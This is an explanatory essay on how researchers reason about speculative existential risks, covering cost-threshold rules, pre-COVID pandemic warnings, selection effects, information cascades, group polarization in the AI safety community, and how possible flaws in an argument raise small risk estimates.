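# Norms for Reasoning about Speculative Existential Risks

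## What is speculative risk reasoning, and why does it need norms?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. The usual candidates include large asteroid impacts, nuclear war, pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) that humans cannot control. No one has ever observed such a catastrophe, so researchers rely largely on speculative risk reasoning, which uses models, analogies and chains of argument to work out what could happen. They can exaggerate a threat or dismiss one, and because the event happens at most once, they can correct these mistakes through experience only slowly, if at all. Much therefore depends on their habits in deciding what to believe.

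### The term and the people who use it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its standard sense in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he counted a risk as existential if its bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". On his account, a conventional world war would not qualify, nor would a Nazi-style regime that lasts a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from either. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that extinction by itself would not work as a definition, because the universe will one day be unable to support life. Humanity will therefore die out eventually whatever anyone does, so the catastrophe would lie in dying out early.

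The early literature grew slowly. A reading list in Effective Altruism Concepts' *Existential risks* includes Jason Matheny's 2007 article in *Risk Analysis*, Bostrom's 2013 case for treating existential risk as a global priority, and his 2016 introductory FAQ. Academic centres at Oxford and Cambridge took up the subject. So did effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, and the rationalist community, whose members try to reason better. The two movements overlap, and many people in both accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time.

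The argument for prioritizing existential risk starts from the size of the stakes. The *Existential risk* entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research, repeats the claim that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying the settlement of space by over 10 million years. Some critics reply that people owe more to those now alive than to those not yet born. Others accept the argument in principle but think the same money would do more good elsewhere, because the risks seem so unlikely and so poorly understood.

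The debate has most recently spread to AI companies. *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?*, a September 2026 New York Times article by Broad and Metz, describes a contingent of AI builders that has always warned of human extinction. Broad and Metz add that many of these people held the belief before the technology had shown much power. Zack Korman, a security entrepreneur who was at Oxford when the subculture formed, told them that too many thinkers "interpret all events in light of this story". His complaint has some force, though the early date of a warning can't count against it, because a warning is only useful if it comes before the thing it warns of. But people who form a belief ahead of the evidence may never have settled what evidence would change it.

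### What makes a claim speculative

A risk claim is speculative when it rests mainly on argument because there is little or no direct evidence or track record. Bostrom told Global Policy that existential risk is "something that has never happened in all of human history", but there is more evidence about some existential risks than others. Currie notes in *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* that asteroids and volcanoes leave marks in the rocks, and humans have survived roughly 100,000 years of these hazards. If natural events had carried a steady 0.3% chance of ending the species each century, the odds of surviving all 1,000 centuries would have been about 5%, so the true figure is probably lower. This inference is weaker than it looks, since only a surviving species can make it. There is no comparable record for engineered viruses or advanced AI.

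Feedback is also much slower than in weather forecasting, where a prediction can be checked the next day. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of some catastrophe at 1% per century, another puts it at 10%, and a decade passes without the catastrophe. The probability of that outcome was about 99.9% if the lower estimate is right and 99.0% if the higher one is. An observer who initially thought the two estimates equally likely to be right should now give the lower one a 50.2% chance.

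Researchers have to fill the gap with argument, which is hard for the systems involved. Currie calls these systems "wild" because their parts depend on one another, so researchers cannot isolate the effect of any one part, and because outside shocks keep disturbing them. For example, an extreme solar flare would knock out satellites and temporarily strip away the ozone layer. To judge whether that would end a civilisation, researchers must guess how trade, transport, health care and politics would fail together. Researchers also don't know whether they have thought of all the serious threats.

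These features come in degrees, so published risk estimates differ in kind. NASA runs a dedicated programme on asteroid threats and, Broad and Metz report, sees almost no chance that an asteroid will endanger humanity this century. In a 2020 book, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from a pandemic at one in 30 over a hundred years. His figure is a credence, a probability that expresses how strongly a person believes a claim, since nobody could have reached it by counting cases. Another careful person could look at the same facts and give a very different figure.

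### Two errors and a threshold

Anyone who judges a claim about a speculative existential risk can err by acting on a threat that doesn't exist (a false alarm) or by ignoring a real one (a missed warning).

Human instinct offers little protection against either. "We tolerate risks that we're used to but fear the new ones," James Hammitt of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis told Broad and Metz, citing people who fear flying more than driving. That would suggest people raise too many alarms about new technology. But Currie cites the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener, who argues that people neglect very rare disasters because they have no memory of one, and because concern can shrink as the number of victims grows. Both effects are plausible, and they may well act on the same threat at different times, with a long period of neglect followed by sudden fear.

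A simple rule gives the trade-off some structure. Suppose a precaution costs C and would wholly avert a loss L, and let p be the probability that the loss will otherwise occur. Without the precaution, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the cost is C for certain. The precaution is worth taking when

p × L > C, that is, when p > C/L.

If guarding against a threat costs C = 1 and prevents a loss of L = 100, it is worthwhile when the threat's probability is above the threshold of 1%. Suppose there are 100 separate threats, each with a 2% chance of being real. Guarding against all of them costs 100 and saves 200 on average, so it is worthwhile, even though an average of 98 alarms will be false. A community that follows the rule perfectly will therefore look wrong nearly all the time to anyone who counts its false alarms. Currie worries that policy-makers may overreact to an early warning and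 then stop listening after several apparent failures. Bad reasoners can also use the same arithmetic to excuse any run of failed predictions, by pointing out that they only ever claimed a 2% chance.

As L grows, the rule's probability threshold shrinks. With C at 1, a loss of 10,000 brings the threshold down to 0.01%, and a loss of 10 million brings it down to one in 10 million. If L includes everyone who might ever live, almost any p exceeds the threshold. Philosophers dispute whether very small probabilities of huge losses should influence decisions at all, but the rule is hard to apply even before that dispute is settled. People can sometimes give reasons for estimating p at 10% rather than 1%, but reasons for choosing one in a million over one in a hundred million are much harder to find. When L is 10 million, only the first of those two estimates exceeds the threshold. Nearly every threat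 that anyone can describe will pass the test, so the rule no longer helps a funder choose among them. The choice then depends on how p was estimated and whether anyone has checked the estimate.

The rule also leaves out the harm a precaution may itself do and the possibility that it only partly works. If the precaution averts a fraction f of the loss, the threshold rises to C/(f × L).

### A missed warning: pandemics before COVID-19

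Pandemic preparedness shows how the rule applies to a threat that has occurred before. In May 2017 the World Bank estimated that containing pandemics would require investing about $1 per person a year, according to BusinessLIVE's *We are ill prepared for a devastating pandemic, the World Bank warns* (2017). A year later the Bank and the World Health Organization (WHO) convened the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent body of 15 political leaders, agency heads and experts. The Board was a reduced version of the high-level council on global health crises that a United Nations panel had requested after the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016. A later task force had recommended a time-limited monitoring body instead.

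In September 2019, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board published its first annual report, *A World at Risk*. The Board's co-chairs described "a very real threat" of a fast-moving respiratory pandemic that could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5% of the world's economy. The report estimated that most countries would need to spend only $1 to $2 per person per year to reach an acceptable level of preparedness, and that spending $1.9 to $3.4 billion a year on stronger human and animal health systems would bring a public benefit of over $30 billion a year. Countries had been drawing up national plans for health security, but none was fully funded. The co-chairs blamed "a cycle of panic and neglect", in which governments spend during an outbreak and forget afterwards.

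Those figures fit the threshold rule. At $2 a head, the world's 7.7 billion people would have paid about $15 billion a year. Five per cent of the world economy was then a little over $4 trillion. C/L is therefore about 0.35% a year, so even without counting deaths or smaller outbreaks, the spending was worthwhile if such a pandemic was expected more than once in 280 years. If preparedness could avert only a third of the loss, the threshold rises to about once in 95 years, close to the gap between the 1918 influenza and 2019.

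Patients with an unexplained pneumonia began arriving in Wuhan's hospitals in December 2019. By October 2020, the world had spent $11 trillion on its response to COVID-19, according to the World Economic Forum's *5 urgent actions to stop future pandemics crushing the global economy* (2020). Global Citizen reported a further $10 trillion in expected losses. By contrast, a new estimate by the Board's co-chair put the cost of strong preparedness at an extra $5 per person a year for five years.

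The Independent Panel, a review body appointed by WHO's Director-General, then examined what governments had done with the advice. In *COVID-19* (2021), it counted at least 11 high-level panels and commissions since the 2009 influenza pandemic, which had issued 16 reports, and found that "the majority of recommendations were never implemented". The Independent Panel's secretariat (2021) found that all the earlier panels it examined had identified similar gaps, so the advice had hardly been obscure or contradictory.

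The lessons from this case are limited. The Panel also found that countries' preparedness scores before 2020 did not predict how well they coped. The United States had the highest overall score on one well-known index, and the Panel thought such measures took too little account of political leadership and public trust. So f, the share of the loss that the recommended spending would have averted, is uncertain, and comparing a few dollars with trillions overstates the precaution's value. COVID-19 was also not an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, and the warning needed little speculation because pandemics have happened many times. Governments had good evidence and a favourable ratio and still did little, which makes this a failure of politics more than of reasoning. It cannot show that people should believe warnings with much weaker support, though it does show that we can't assume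 somebody is taking a precaution just because it is cheap and well argued.

The neglect continued even after the disaster. Clark and Johnson Sirleaf (2024), in *No Time to Gamble*, found "a dangerous lack of progress" on the recommendations of the Panel they had led. By May 2026, development aid for health had fallen to its 2009 level, according to Business Standard's *World is more vulnerable to pandemics despite Covid-19 lessons, warns WHO*. World leaders renewed their commitment to preparedness at the United Nations that September. The draft text before them, the United Nations' *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), described the world as "still insufficiently prepared".

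### Why the ordinary norms of science fit poorly

An epistemic norm is a shared rule, written or unwritten, about when to accept, share or challenge a claim. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) gives everyday examples: researchers must register a hypothesis before they test it, and others must be able to replicate their findings. The best-known set is the four norms of science that the sociologist Robert Merton described in 1942. Scientists should share their findings openly (communalism), judge a claim by its method and not by who makes it (universalism), keep personal advantage out of their conclusions (disinterestedness), and test a claim as a whole community before relying on it (organised scepticism).

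All four norms depend on the possibility of a test. When a laboratory can repeat an experiment, it matters little whether the first author was famous or stood to gain, because repeating it can show whether the result holds. Without a test, readers fall back on reputation, which universalism was meant to prevent, and interests become harder to discount. An AI company profits if people think its product is safe, while a researcher whose salary depends on a threat has some reason to keep finding it threatening. Open sharing poses a different problem, since a detailed account of how to cause a catastrophe may help someone cause one.

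For AI, the central difficulty according to Navaie is that researchers cannot ethically "test to failure" when the failure could harm a whole civilisation. Aviation regulators aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and they have long records of flights and faults to draw on. AI researchers have no such base rates. Navaie therefore proposes demanding stronger evidence as the possible harm grows more severe and less reversible, and scrutinising every claim of safety as though it were false. Several other authors have drafted similar codes of practice. Such scrutiny guards well against missed warnings, but if it were applied only to claims of safety, claims of danger would be accepted more easily and the community would unintentionally drift towards false alarms.

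Currie makes nearly the opposite complaint about ordinary science, that it is too cautious about what it investigates. Scientists depend on their peers for jobs, grants and publication, and funders like projects with clear goals and likely results. In Britain, by one count he cites, only three or four in every hundred doctoral students get a permanent university post, so few can risk an eccentric topic. A scientist who raises the alarm about a technology in their own field may also drive away funders. These incentives keep most researchers close to familiar questions, where they are unlikely to find a threat that nobody has met before. Currie wants a more exploratory science, but admits that his account does not clearly separate a creative search from a chaotic one.

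The two proposals are compatible if they apply at different stages. A community can be generous about which threats it first examines and strict about which ones it asks the world to act on, but it can't wait for proof. Currie compares the field with conservation biology, which the biologist Michael Soulé called a crisis discipline because its practitioners must often give advice before they are comfortable with the theory or the data. He is also encouraged by palaeontologists, who study events that happened only once and make progress by drawing partial analogies and deriving testable predictions from broader narratives. Their methods seem worth borrowing, but the stakes in palaeontology are lower. Governments don't spend billions based on its theories, and palaeontologists have time to correct their mistakes.

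## How can a group of careful people misjudge a distant threat?

Researchers who study distant threats can rarely check their predictions against events, so they depend on one another to catch mistakes. This works well when many people examine a claim separately before comparing notes. But if they all began with the same leaning or heard the claim from the same source, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems. The group can then end up far from the truth even though each member is careful, honest and reasoning sensibly from what they know.

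### Who joins the field

Researchers mostly choose their own subjects, and people who think a threat is serious are more likely to spend a career on it than people who think it is negligible. The average estimate of the risk will therefore tend to be higher inside the field than outside it, even if joining the field changes nobody's mind.

The size of this selection effect depends on how widely opinions vary. It is easiest to calculate with odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 1% risk has odds of 1 to 99. The base-10 logarithm of these odds, called the log10-odds, is about −2. An even chance has log10-odds of 0, and each increase of 1 multiplies the odds by ten.

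Suppose that opinions in some large population form a bell curve on this scale, centred on 1% and with a standard deviation of 1. About two-thirds of people then put the risk between 0.1% and 9%. Suppose also that only people more than one standard deviation above the centre join the field. They make up about 16% of the population, and their average lies 1.53 standard deviations above the centre:

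−2.00 + 1.53 = −0.47.

That means odds of about 0.34 to 1, or a probability of 25%. A survey of the field would find a typical estimate 25 times that of the wider population, even though nobody had learned anything by joining it.

If a company hired from the same population but chose only people whose estimates were more than one standard deviation below the centre, its staff would hold the opposite view, typically putting the risk near 0.03%. Members of both groups could truthfully say that their colleagues had thought about the question and broadly agreed with them.

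The assumed spread of opinion is fairly realistic, at least for AI. The commentator Richard Hanania cites a December 2024 survey of researchers about the probability of extinction or extreme disempowerment. A quarter of them put it at 1% or less, the median was 10%, and a quarter put it at 25% or more. A bell curve with quartiles that far apart would have a standard deviation of about 1.1. But the survey covers only people who chose to be researchers, so it omits the views of those who stayed away. The sharp cut-off is less realistic, because people also enter a field for the salary, the mathematics or their friends. A looser filter would produce a smaller shift.

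Whether the shift is an error depends on why opinions differed. If everyone had the same facts and differed only in temperament, the spread is noise and the population's 1% is the better guide. If the worried people knew something the others didn't, the field may be right, just as volcanologists are probably right about a volcano. Suppose half of the variance reflects knowledge and half noise. The usual statistical correction would then halve the distance between the field and the population on the log-odds scale, bringing the field's 25% down to about 5.5%. It is hard to see how anyone could measure that share for a threat that has never occurred.

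### One argument heard three times

People inside a field also hear its main arguments over and over. One measure of an argument's strength is the likelihood ratio of its evidence, which is the probability of finding the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of finding it if the claim is false. A person who learns of the evidence should multiply their odds that the claim is true by this ratio.

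Take someone who starts with a 1% credence in a threat and meets an argument with a likelihood ratio of 5. Their odds rise from 1/99 to 5/99, which is a probability of 4.8%. Suppose they then come across the same argument in a lecture and again from a friend, and treat each occasion as independent evidence. They multiply by 5 three times:

(1/99) × 5 × 5 × 5 = 125/99, or a probability of 56%.

They now think the catastrophe is more likely than not because of an argument that justifies a credence of under 5%. Few people calculate this explicitly, but the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1999), in *The Law of Group Polarization*, observes that arguments can seem weighty simply because they are emphasized and repeated. Repetition can produce complacency just as easily. A reassuring argument with a ratio of 1/5, counted three times, would lower the same person's credence from 1% to 0.008%.

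If a friend repeats the argument after checking it, and would have rejected a bad one, the friend's endorsement is some evidence that it is sound. The multiplier should then be above 5, but still well below 125 if the friend relied on the same book and might have missed the same flaw.

Deference to respected figures makes double counting much harder to notice, because people usually report a conclusion without saying how much of it they borrowed. Suppose two researchers start with a credence of 1%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5. They pool their evidence, which gives a combined ratio of 25, and correctly arrive at 20%. A newcomer who also starts at 1% then asks each of them for an estimate, and both say 20%. If the newcomer treats these estimates as independent and multiplies two ratios of 25, the result is a credence of 86%, although all the evidence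 that anyone holds supports only 20%. The newcomer was right to respect both researchers, but needed only one of their estimates to reach the correct answer.

### Following those who went before

Unlike double counting, which a careful enough person could avoid, an information cascade can mislead a group whose members make no mistakes. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, define it as a situation in which people do best to copy those who went before, regardless of their own information. They illustrate it with a paper submitted to one journal after another. If the second referee learns that the first journal rejected the paper, he or she has reason to think less of it. A third referee who hears of both rejections has more reason still, even if the second referee was partly following the first.

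Their model applies easily to a distant threat. Suppose several funders decide, one after another, whether to support work on it. The threat is equally likely to be real or not, and each funder investigates privately and gets the right answer 70% of the time. Later funders can see earlier decisions but not the findings behind them. When the evidence is evenly balanced, a funder follows their own finding.

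The first funder acts on her own finding, so the second can tell what it was. He also acts on his own finding, because it either agrees with hers or leaves the evidence balanced. The third funder can therefore work out both findings. If they agree, together they outweigh whatever she found, so she copies the first two funders. The fourth funder learns nothing new from her decision, which leaves him in the same position, so he copies too, as does everyone after him. If the first two findings disagree, they cancel out, and the third funder is in the same position as the first.

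So the cascade starts with the first pair who agree. Both members of a pair are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The other 42% of pairs disagree and leave the matter open. The share of cascades that settle on the wrong answer is therefore

0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.09 / 0.58 = 15.5%.

The 15.5% error rate is lower than the 30% rate of a funder acting alone, but it stays the same however many funders follow. On average, only about three and a half funders use their own findings before the copying begins. If 101 funders had instead published their findings and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong less than once in 10,000 cases.

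The 15.5% figure comes from the version of the model in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021). In the 1992 version, people toss a coin when the evidence is balanced, and the share of wrong cascades rises to about 25%. In both versions, the outcome depends heavily on early luck. If the first two findings suggest the threat is real and the next two suggest it isn't, everyone funds the work, but if the same four findings arrive in the opposite order, nobody does, and a real threat may go neglected for a long time.

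The funders need not be overconfident. A funder who understands the process knows that the whole sequence rests on two findings, so she should be 84.5% sure whether she is third in line or thousandth, since her position adds no evidence. An outsider who sees a thousand funders agree is the most likely to go wrong, by assuming that each of them investigated separately.

A highly respected figure can make matters worse, even if the respect is deserved. Suppose the first funder is right 75% of the time and everyone else 70%. The second funder and everyone after him should follow her even when their own findings disagree, because hers is more reliable. The group then depends on one person's finding and is wrong 25% of the time, compared with 15.5% when every funder is right 70% of the time. If she speaks third instead, the group is wrong 19.5% of the time, because two other findings have already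 come out.

Cascades are also fragile, since so little evidence supports them. If one follower in the 70% group published a contrary finding, the evidence behind the consensus would fall from two findings to one, and the next funder with a contrary finding would be free to act on it. The 2021 survey suggests that this could explain why a group's opinion sometimes changes suddenly after minor news.

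A more basic limit is that the model depends on funders being able to say only yes or no. If each person instead states a probability, and the scale is fine enough, a small difference in what they know changes what they say. Others can then infer that person's private evidence, and the group eventually learns the truth. But Bikhchandani and colleagues show that cascades can return if the scale is cut short, for example when nobody can state a figure above 75%. Researchers who publish their reasoning and a numerical credence are therefore much less exposed to cascades than the model suggests. People who must choose whether to fund a project, take a job or sign a letter are closer to the yes-or-no case, and outsiders often judge the strength of a concern by counting those choices.

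### What discussion does to a group

In a pure cascade nobody exchanges reasons, so discussion often helps. But in many experiments, it has moved people who already leaned the same way further in that direction, an effect known as group polarization.

Sunstein describes the experiments that began this research, which the management student J. A. F. Stoner first reported in 1961. Stoner gave male graduate students twelve problems about risk. In one, a man with a secure job for life could move to a new company with an uncertain future, and the students had to give the lowest probability of the company being financially sound that would justify the move. Each student answered alone, discussed the problems in a group that reached a unanimous decision, and then answered privately again. Twelve of the thirteen groups chose more risk than their members had typically favoured at the start. In the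 second private answers, 39% moved towards risk, 16% moved towards caution and 45% didn't move.

Discussion tends to move a group further in the direction it already leans, while groups that begin near the middle move little. Early experiments seemed to show that groups simply liked risk, but later ones found problems that reliably made groups more cautious, such as whether to marry, or whether to board a plane despite severe stomach pain. Judgements of probability shift in the same way. Chicago Booth's *Polarization* gives an example in which people estimate, on a scale from zero to eight, how likely a product is to reach a sales target. A group whose median answer is six before discussion will usually settle on seven, while a group that starts at three will usually settle on two. Discussion should therefore make a group of worried people more worried and a group of sceptics more dismissive.

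Psychologists have two main explanations, and Sunstein reports strong support for both. One is that people compare themselves with others. Someone who likes to think of himself as fairly bold may discover that his colleagues are bolder, and adjust his position. Learning the others' positions without discussion produces about half of the usual shift towards risk. The other explanation is that when a group has a shared leaning, each member has thought of a few reasons for the common view, so by the end of the meeting everyone has heard all of those reasons and very few against it. It is rational to change one's mind on hearing a new and valid argument, but the group's composition determined which arguments anyone would think of.

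Some arguments are easier to make than others. In a study of mock juries by Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, discussion raised almost every punitive damages award, even the low ones that ordinary group polarization would have lowered. Most of the law students the researchers later questioned agreed that it is easier to argue for a higher award than a lower one. Something similar may happen when people discuss catastrophes. It is easy to ask what will happen if the group is wrong, and awkward to reply that the group should worry less about human extinction. In a company that fears losing to a competitor, the person who urges speed may have the same advantage. Sunstein describes no experiment that tests either possibility.

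A decade later Sunstein (2009), in *Going to Extremes*, stated the general finding with little qualification. A Progressive Policy Institute review of the book describes an experiment with all-liberal and all-conservative groups, where members of almost every group held more extreme opinions after talking. But the effect has limits. Nearly half of Stoner's students kept their original answers. When experimenters put three people from one extreme together with three from the other, the six moved towards the middle, most of all on obscure questions of fact. If one member knows the answer to a factual question, the group tends to move towards that person. Sunstein (2000) notes that discussion groups run by the political scientist James Fishkin did not systematically polarize, and attributes this to the prepared materials Fishkin gave them on each issue.

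It isn't clear how much of this applies to existential risk. The experiments lasted hours, whereas researchers in a field may talk to one another for twenty years. Sunstein suspected that repeated discussion would push groups further, but he presented this as a thought experiment because he could find no study of it. Long acquaintance also gives people time to hear objections. An experiment with psychology students is more relevant to communities that meet online. The students discussed issues such as nuclear power either face to face or by computer from separate rooms, and the experimenters stressed either their group membership or their individuality. Opinions polarized most among students who could not see one another and thought of themselves as a group. Anonymity alone did not cause this, because opinions polarized least among students who also could not see one another but thought of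 themselves as individuals.

Polarization can also lead members who dislike the direction of a group's views to leave, which shifts the group's average view again. Anyone who then surveys the remaining members will find strong agreement, but will miss the people who disagreed enough to leave.

### Evidence from AI safety

These mechanisms are well established in models or laboratories, but those findings don't show how much they have influenced any real group of researchers. The most direct attempt to study such a group is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Its summary, which the center reproduced for Ahmed's talk there, refers to a culture that "fuses their moral convictions and knowledge claims". Ahmed and colleagues argue that effective altruists, longtermists and students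 of existential risk have merged into one community, whose ways of recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other.

They examine four practices: online community-building, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. To show how these fit together, they imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the web forums and decides to work on risks from AI. The student takes a job at a technology company and keeps reading safety papers that colleagues post to the same forums. No one deceives the student. But the people who explain why the problem matters also give career advice, and the student may never spend much time with anyone who has considered the arguments and rejected them.

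The mechanisms above could plausibly operate through each of these practices. Career advice can select people who are already worried. Forum members can repeat one argument in many forms. Published forecasts can spread a few people's judgement to thousands who have no independent view, and prizes can draw effort towards questions that a funder already thinks important. Money can strengthen all these effects. Ahmed and colleagues point to the FTX Future Fund, through which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried supported many of the community's projects in 2022, before his company went bankrupt.

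This evidence helps explain how beliefs could spread, but it is of little use in judging whether they are true. Ahmed and colleagues did not measure what people believed before and after joining, or compare AI safety with another field. Climate scientists and cancer researchers also advise students, publish forecasts and award prizes. A community that had discovered a real danger would presumably recruit people and spread the news too, so these practices hardly help distinguish a sound belief from an unsound one. To make that distinction, researchers would need to record people's opinions at the start and then follow those who left as well as those who stayed.

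Ahmed and colleagues also wrote from a definite position. Their study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. Tech Policy Press' podcast about that issue, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes the complaint that a small group of industrialists limits what computer scientists can publish. The hosts of another podcast, *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, summarise Ahmed's view as that the AI safety community is "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency". This doesn't make the study wrong, but its analysis would also apply to critics of AI safety, including AI ethics researchers who study the harms of existing systems, because they too recruit like-minded people and repeat one another's arguments.

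Some evidence counts against the picture of a closed circle. In 2023, Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, ran a contest for essays that might change its view of when transformative AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. The contest drew 135 entries, according to *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023). The funder also gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on a tournament about existential risk. A prize of this kind can attract disagreement, but only from critics who hear about it and expect a fair reading.

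Forecasting also has both risks and benefits. In a forum exchange titled *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, a defender of the Institute writes that forecasts play "a huge role" in individual career decisions, which is roughly what Ahmed and colleagues worry about. The same writer argues that forecasting makes people state specific beliefs that others can hold them to, and that comparing the safety community's forecasts with those of more typical experts helps show how far to trust the community. That comparison is about the best available check on selection, provided the other experts have spent enough time on the question.

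*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts in the field, who were asked to answer from their own understanding rather than defer to others. Asking for independent opinions is a sensible precaution against double counting. The experts disagreed more than an outsider might expect, which is good evidence that the field has no single doctrine but weaker evidence against selection. In the earlier example, where only people above 9% joined, one member in twenty would still put the risk above 72%. Such a group could argue about whether the risk was 10% or 70% without including anyone who thought it was 1%.

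Those missing people may well be in universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia. They avoided some of academia's bad habits but may also have lost some of its strengths. Their reasons were understandable, since for a long time it was hard to warn about human extinction while pursuing a university career.

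### The fear of looking foolish

Everything described so far could lead a group to dismiss a threat as easily as to exaggerate it, but critics of existential-risk research mostly worry about exaggeration. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, the philosopher Huw Price (2022) argues instead that scientists will often fail to raise or investigate a strange warning because they fear for their reputations.

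Price helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. In 2012 he told the astronomer Martin Rees that some of the topics they hoped to study seemed "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said the project mattered because serious risks might be going unexamined for seeming flakey. They hoped Cambridge's name would make it safer for others to study such risks.

Price's main example is cold fusion. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons claimed to have produced nuclear reactions near room temperature. Other laboratories could not reproduce the result, and most physicists came to regard the subject as pseudoscience. Price argues that it then fell into a "reputation trap", in which anyone who took new evidence seriously risked their standing. Most respectable scientists therefore did not look at it, and justified this by saying that the subject was already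 discredited. He regards this as circular, because a failure to replicate is only ever provisional. He also recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of power from atoms as "moonshine" the day before Leo Szilard worked out the principle of the nuclear chain reaction.

The argument depends on the same comparison as the threshold rule for precautions, so it doesn't require cold fusion to be real. A cheap new source of clean energy would be enormously valuable and a few more experiments would cost little, so even a small probability of success could justify them. Price thinks some catastrophic risks have the same structure. If a scientist notices an unlikely route to a new pandemic, listening politely takes almost no effort, while wrongly dismissing the warning could lead to millions of deaths.

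Price's own experience shows why scientists are wary. In 2011 he made a dinner bet with a physicist friend about two surprising claims from Italy. One was that neutrinos had travelled faster than light, an error caused by a loose optical cable. The other came from Andrea Rossi, an engineer who said he had a working cold fusion reactor. By 2015 Price was impressed and predicted that the field would soon be mainstream. Physicists had tested a device and reported excess heat, experimenters in Russia and China claimed to have duplicated it, two Swedish physicists had proposed a mechanism, and an investor was endorsing the technology. The investor's company then refused to pay Rossi $89 million after a year-long test, Rossi sued, and the two sides settled in 2017. Price attended a demonstration in Stockholm later that year and left with little confidence in Rossi's claims.

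Price never called the evidence conclusive, but his list of encouraging reports looks like the double counting described earlier. The physicists tested Rossi's own device, the duplications followed details in their report, and the proposed mechanism drew partly on the same tests. One undetected error or deception could have accounted for most of the evidence. Price also treats some setbacks as further signs of the trap, including a physicist's veto of one of his articles for an anthology of science writing. A sensible physicist might have vetoed it whether or not a trap existed, so the veto hardly counts as evidence for one.

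The argument holds in a narrower form despite these problems. When Price says that a false positive costs very little, he means the cost of investigating a claim. That seems right for a few laboratory experiments, and it fits a policy of examining strange threats generously. It doesn't hold for a request that governments halt a technology. Price admits that he isn't sure how to remove the trap without letting in many bad ideas.

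Scientists may also warn too little about the risks of their own work. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016), a law review article, contrasts two standards in the United States. Regulators often step in when a private company's activity carries a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. Yet in 2000 a government laboratory started a particle collider after one risk model put an upper limit of one in 10,000 on the chance of creating a dangerous particle that might destroy the Earth. The laboratory's expert reviewers thought this left "a comfortable margin of error", though in a later version they lowered the limit to one in 100,000. These were upper limits, and all serious commentators thought the true probability was small. But a one-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone equals about 700,000 deaths on average. Johnson argues that agencies judge such risks poorly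 because they have an interest in going ahead, and because risks that sound like science fiction are hard to take seriously. Selection probably contributes too, since physicists who thought a collider might end the world would be unlikely to apply for a job there.

Fear for their reputation can keep people from voicing either concern or doubt about a risk, depending on whose opinion they value. A physicist may keep quiet about a strange risk in front of other physicists. A researcher at an organisation that exists to prevent a catastrophe may find it just as hard to tell colleagues that the catastrophe is unlikely. Sunstein calls it a reputational cascade when each person's silence makes the next person think that everyone agrees.

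In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch showed that the pressure to agree with a group can be strong even on a trivial question. He asked people to match the length of a line after several actors had given the same wrong answer. People who almost never made a mistake alone gave the wrong answer 37% of the time. When just one other person in the room answered correctly, their errors fell by three-quarters.

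## How much weight can a speculative probability bear?

Even a researcher who resists all group pressure has to turn an argument into a probability, and that probability can't be more reliable than the argument behind it. If a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that estimate depends on the report containing no serious mistake, and experts make serious mistakes far more often than once in a billion reports.

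### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to include that possibility in the estimate. Let X be the catastrophe, let A mean that the argument is sound, and let P(X|A) be the probability of X if A is true. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

A report normally supplies only P(X|A). Suppose this is one in a billion, the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The total is

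(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶,

or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of that risk comes from the chance that the authors are wrong, so a more precise calculation within the same argument would hardly change it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* makes the same complaint about a physicist who spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a particle-collider disaster.

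A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw may be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. Hospital studies suggest that staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time, despite having every reason to be careful. The model or its underlying theory can also be wrong. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model neglected lithium-7's contribution. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats it, so checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the error.

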